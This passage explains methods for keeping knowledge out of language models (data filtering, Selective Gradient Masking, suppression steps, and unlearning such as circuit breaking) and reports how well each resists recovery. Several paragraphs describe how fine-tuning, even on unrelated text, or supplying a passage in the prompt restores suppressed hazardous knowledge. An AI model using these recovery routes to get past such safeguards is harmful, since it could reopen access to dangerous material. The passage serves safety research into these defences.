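O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to bioweapons. Even this text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the models from learning the material, while circuit breaking had only hidden it.

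A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that can search the web could find Varn's birthplace even if its training data didn't include it.

### Training that tolerates missed documents

Some methods reduce the need for a complete list by changing how the model trains. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the test with Spanish stories, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other internal units in each layer. Training treats three groups of documents differently:

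- Documents labeled as unwanted update only the reserved part.
- Documents known to be harmless train the model with the reserved part switched off.
- Unlabeled documents update the whole network as usual.

Missed Spanish stories are among the unlabeled documents. The reserved part of the model already specializes in Spanish, so it absorbs most of what the model learns from these stories. After training, the developers set the reserved part to zero.

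In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens. After the developers switched off the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, about 0.7% of the amount missed. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the stories, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a second experiment, on biology in Wikipedia, the method also removed more knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general performance, but it needed about 5% more training compute.

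This wouldn't help Varn if she made her request after training, because developers have to choose beforehand what goes in the reserved part. Spanish and biology also have distinctive vocabularies, while a page about Varn's birth looks much like any other biography. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites work by Ghosal and colleagues that uses a similar design to isolate what a model memorizes from individual examples. That comes closer to supporting later removal requests, but someone would still have to work out which examples contained the fact.

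Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes medical text less probable, which adds about 2% to the compute. For these steps they used only the highest-scoring medical documents, which they selected with 94% precision but 51% recall. The models still became worse at medicine in general, including on exam questions and research papers that weren't in the suppression data. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone.

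The suppressed model apparently avoided medical text as well as lacking knowledge of it. Before fine-tuning, its loss on medical papers was 8.04 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 higher after filtering alone. This may be acceptable for dangerous knowledge, but it falls short of the classical standard, which is to behave like a retrained model. Glarou and Jaggi applied suppression after a filter with 99% recall, so their main results don't show that suppression can replace a thorough search.

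### Unlearning without the original documents

RMU and circuit breaking need only some text on the subject, not the documents the model originally learned from. For Varn, developers could write a few hundred questions and sentences about her birthplace and train the model not to give the answer.

However, the knowledge often comes back easily. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and O'Brien and colleagues' test with Wikipedia text shows that fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking even by accident. The risk is smaller if the developer keeps the weights private and controls all later training, but the developer would still have to repeat the tests after each update.

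Filtering and unlearning also protect against different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results when they applied circuit breaking to filtered models. Filtering made the knowledge harder to restore, and circuit breaking stopped the models from using a passage in the prompt. No combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and also gave it the passage.

Developers could delete every document that names Varn before training, then test the trained model and use unlearning to remove her birthplace from the model if it still gives the answer. The ostrine page would stay in the corpus, but developers could notice that the model had learned from it without having to find the page.
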